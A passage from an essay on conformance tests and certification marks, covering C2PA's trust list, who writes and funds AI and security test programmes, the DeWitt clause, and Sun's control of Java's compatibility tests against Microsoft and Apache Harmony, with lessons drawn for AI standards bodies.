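1. An authority shows that it meets C2PA's rules and joins the list.
2. It issues a signing certificate to an approved product, at the appropriate assurance level.
3. The product signs a record and attaches it to a picture.
4. A viewer's software checks that the picture and record haven't changed since, and that the certificate leads back to a listed authority.

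Anyone can follow the specification and sign a picture with a homemade certificate. Even if the signature is mathematically correct, the viewer's software will report the signer as unrecognised. The list therefore makes conformance more than a badge, because other programs check it automatically.

The list can't prevent a trusted device from signing a picture it didn't take. In 2025 a photographer, Adam Horshack, found that a Nikon Z6III camera would do this if the user combined exposures in a certain way, and he obtained valid credentials for an AI-generated picture. A test that checked only the format and the signature would have passed it. Nikon suspended its authenticity service and revoked the certificates.

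Even a camera without such a fault can photograph a fake picture on a screen. Content Credentials may help a news editor trace a file, but the editor still has to decide whether the picture is misleading.

### Who controls the tests

These programmes differ in what they test and in how much an outsider can learn from them:

| Programme | What a result concerns | Who writes the tests | What the public sees |
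|---|---|---|---|
| NIST's cryptographic validation | Security | NIST and its Canadian partner | Products that passed |
| AITE | Performance on particular tasks | NIST and the organisations supplying data | Scores of named models |
| AILuminate | Safety of a chatbot's answers | MLCommons' working groups | Grades, including poor ones |
| C2PA | Provenance records and the security of signing | The coalition | Products that passed |
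| MCP's SDK tiers | Mostly compatibility, with some security checks | The protocol's contributors | The tests and the results |

A buyer could easily confuse an SDK's conformance with an agent's safety. An SDK in MCP's top tier may connect an agent to other software perfectly, but its rating doesn't show whether the agent will misuse that software.

Companies often help write the tests used on their own products. People from Microsoft, Intel, Qualcomm and ByteDance contributed to MLCommons' template, along with academics and smaller firms. Excluding the companies being tested would lose much of the available expertise, but they may neglect hazards that would make their products look bad. If a working group published the proposals it rejected, with its reasons, outsiders could look for such gaps.

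Funding creates a similar pressure. NIST's validation relies on suppliers' fees as well as public funds, while consortia depend heavily on their members for money. A consortium that published a grade of Poor for one of its largest members would risk losing money. Before anyone knows the results, it can protect itself by committing to publish them.

The right to publish failures matters most when the owner of a product or test wants to hide them. In the early 1980s David DeWitt, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin, and colleagues published a comparison of database programs in which Oracle's did badly. Oracle then added a licence term that forbade customers to publish benchmark results without its permission. Other database companies copied this "DeWitt clause". If an AI company's terms of service contained one, outsiders could run an open conformance suite on its model but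 could not publish the results without the company's permission.

### How a trademark enforces a result

A standards body usually can't stop a company from selling a product that fails its tests, but it can own a name or logo and license it only for products that pass. It can sue a company that uses the name or logo without permission or breaks the terms of its licence.

Sun Microsystems required licensees of its programming language Java to pass its compatibility tests, because it had promised developers that a program written once would run on any computer with Java. In 1997 it sued Microsoft, whose version left out some standard features and added others that worked only on Windows. The following year a federal judge temporarily barred Microsoft from using Sun's "Java Compatible" logo on products that failed the tests. The companies settled in 2001, with Microsoft paying $20 million and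 permanently giving up the logo.

The Java trademark protected developers from writing programs for "Java" that turned out to run on only one company's system. A trademark on a label such as "stops on command" could similarly protect people who rely on the label, if its owner tested products fairly and withdrew the label from those that failed.

MLCommons has a milder rule for its MLPerf speed tests. Companies may use the MLPerf name for results that MLCommons hasn't reviewed, as long as they label them as unverified.

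### Apache Harmony and the Java test kit

Sun's control of the same tests later blocked an independent implementation. In 2005 the Apache Software Foundation, a charity that supports open-source software, started Harmony, a new version of Java written without Sun's code. Harmony had to pass Sun's Technology Compatibility Kit before Apache could call it compatible and receive the accompanying copyright and patent rights.

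Apache asked Sun for the kit in 2006. Sun offered a licence that would have barred the tested software from use on some devices, such as information kiosks. Apache couldn't accept this, because its own licence lets people use its software for any purpose. It published an open letter in April 2007 arguing that the restriction broke the agreement under which companies jointly developed Java's specifications.

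Sun had reason to want control because it earned money by licensing Java for mobile phones, and a free implementation could have replaced the paid one. Its experience with Microsoft also made fragmentation a credible worry. But restrictions on where people may use a product do not make it more compatible. If Harmony had passed every test on an ordinary computer, the same software would have been just as faithful to the specification in a kiosk.

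In August 2007 Sun made the kit available to some open-source projects, but only if they derived most of their code from OpenJDK, Sun's own open-source version of Java. This excluded the project that had started afresh, whose results would have been better evidence about the specification. The eligible projects shared Sun's code and probably its misreadings of the specification.

Harmony's developers could still write tests and publish their code, but they could not show users a result from the official kit or find out which of its tests their code would have failed. Even with a licence, they would have had trouble using the results openly, because Sun's terms kept its test kits confidential and Apache made volunteers sign non-disclosure agreements before seeing one.

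Oracle had supported removing the restriction before it bought Sun in 2010, but kept it afterward. IBM, one of Harmony's main supporters, moved its effort to OpenJDK that October. In December, Apache resigned from the committee that oversaw Java's specifications, and it retired Harmony in November 2011.

The test kit was one of several reasons Harmony ended. After Sun released its own code, many people no longer needed another open-source version, and IBM's departure removed many of the developers. But IBM might have had more reason to stay if Harmony could have become an official implementation. Google used many of Harmony's libraries in Android, which shows that the code was valuable without Sun's approval. That use also led to a decade of litigation with Oracle over Java's interfaces, which Google won in the Supreme Court in 2021.

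An AI company could repeat this pattern without refusing anyone outright. It might publish a specification for agent runtimes, then license its test suite only to products built with its own SDK. Buyers would then have no evidence that another team could build a conforming runtime from the specification.

Java's business edition eventually came under a better arrangement when Oracle handed it to the Eclipse Foundation, another open-source organisation, which renamed it Jakarta EE and published the source code of the tests. Anyone can study them and propose corrections, but a supplier that wants to use the "Jakarta EE Compatible" logo must pass the official release of the tests and publish its results. The foundation controls the name, as the OpenID Foundation controls its certification mark, but it does not control who may build a product or look for faults in the tests.

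An AI standards body could write these terms into its licence before it certifies any products. Sun was already earning money from the restrictions when it faced the question, which made them much harder to give up.
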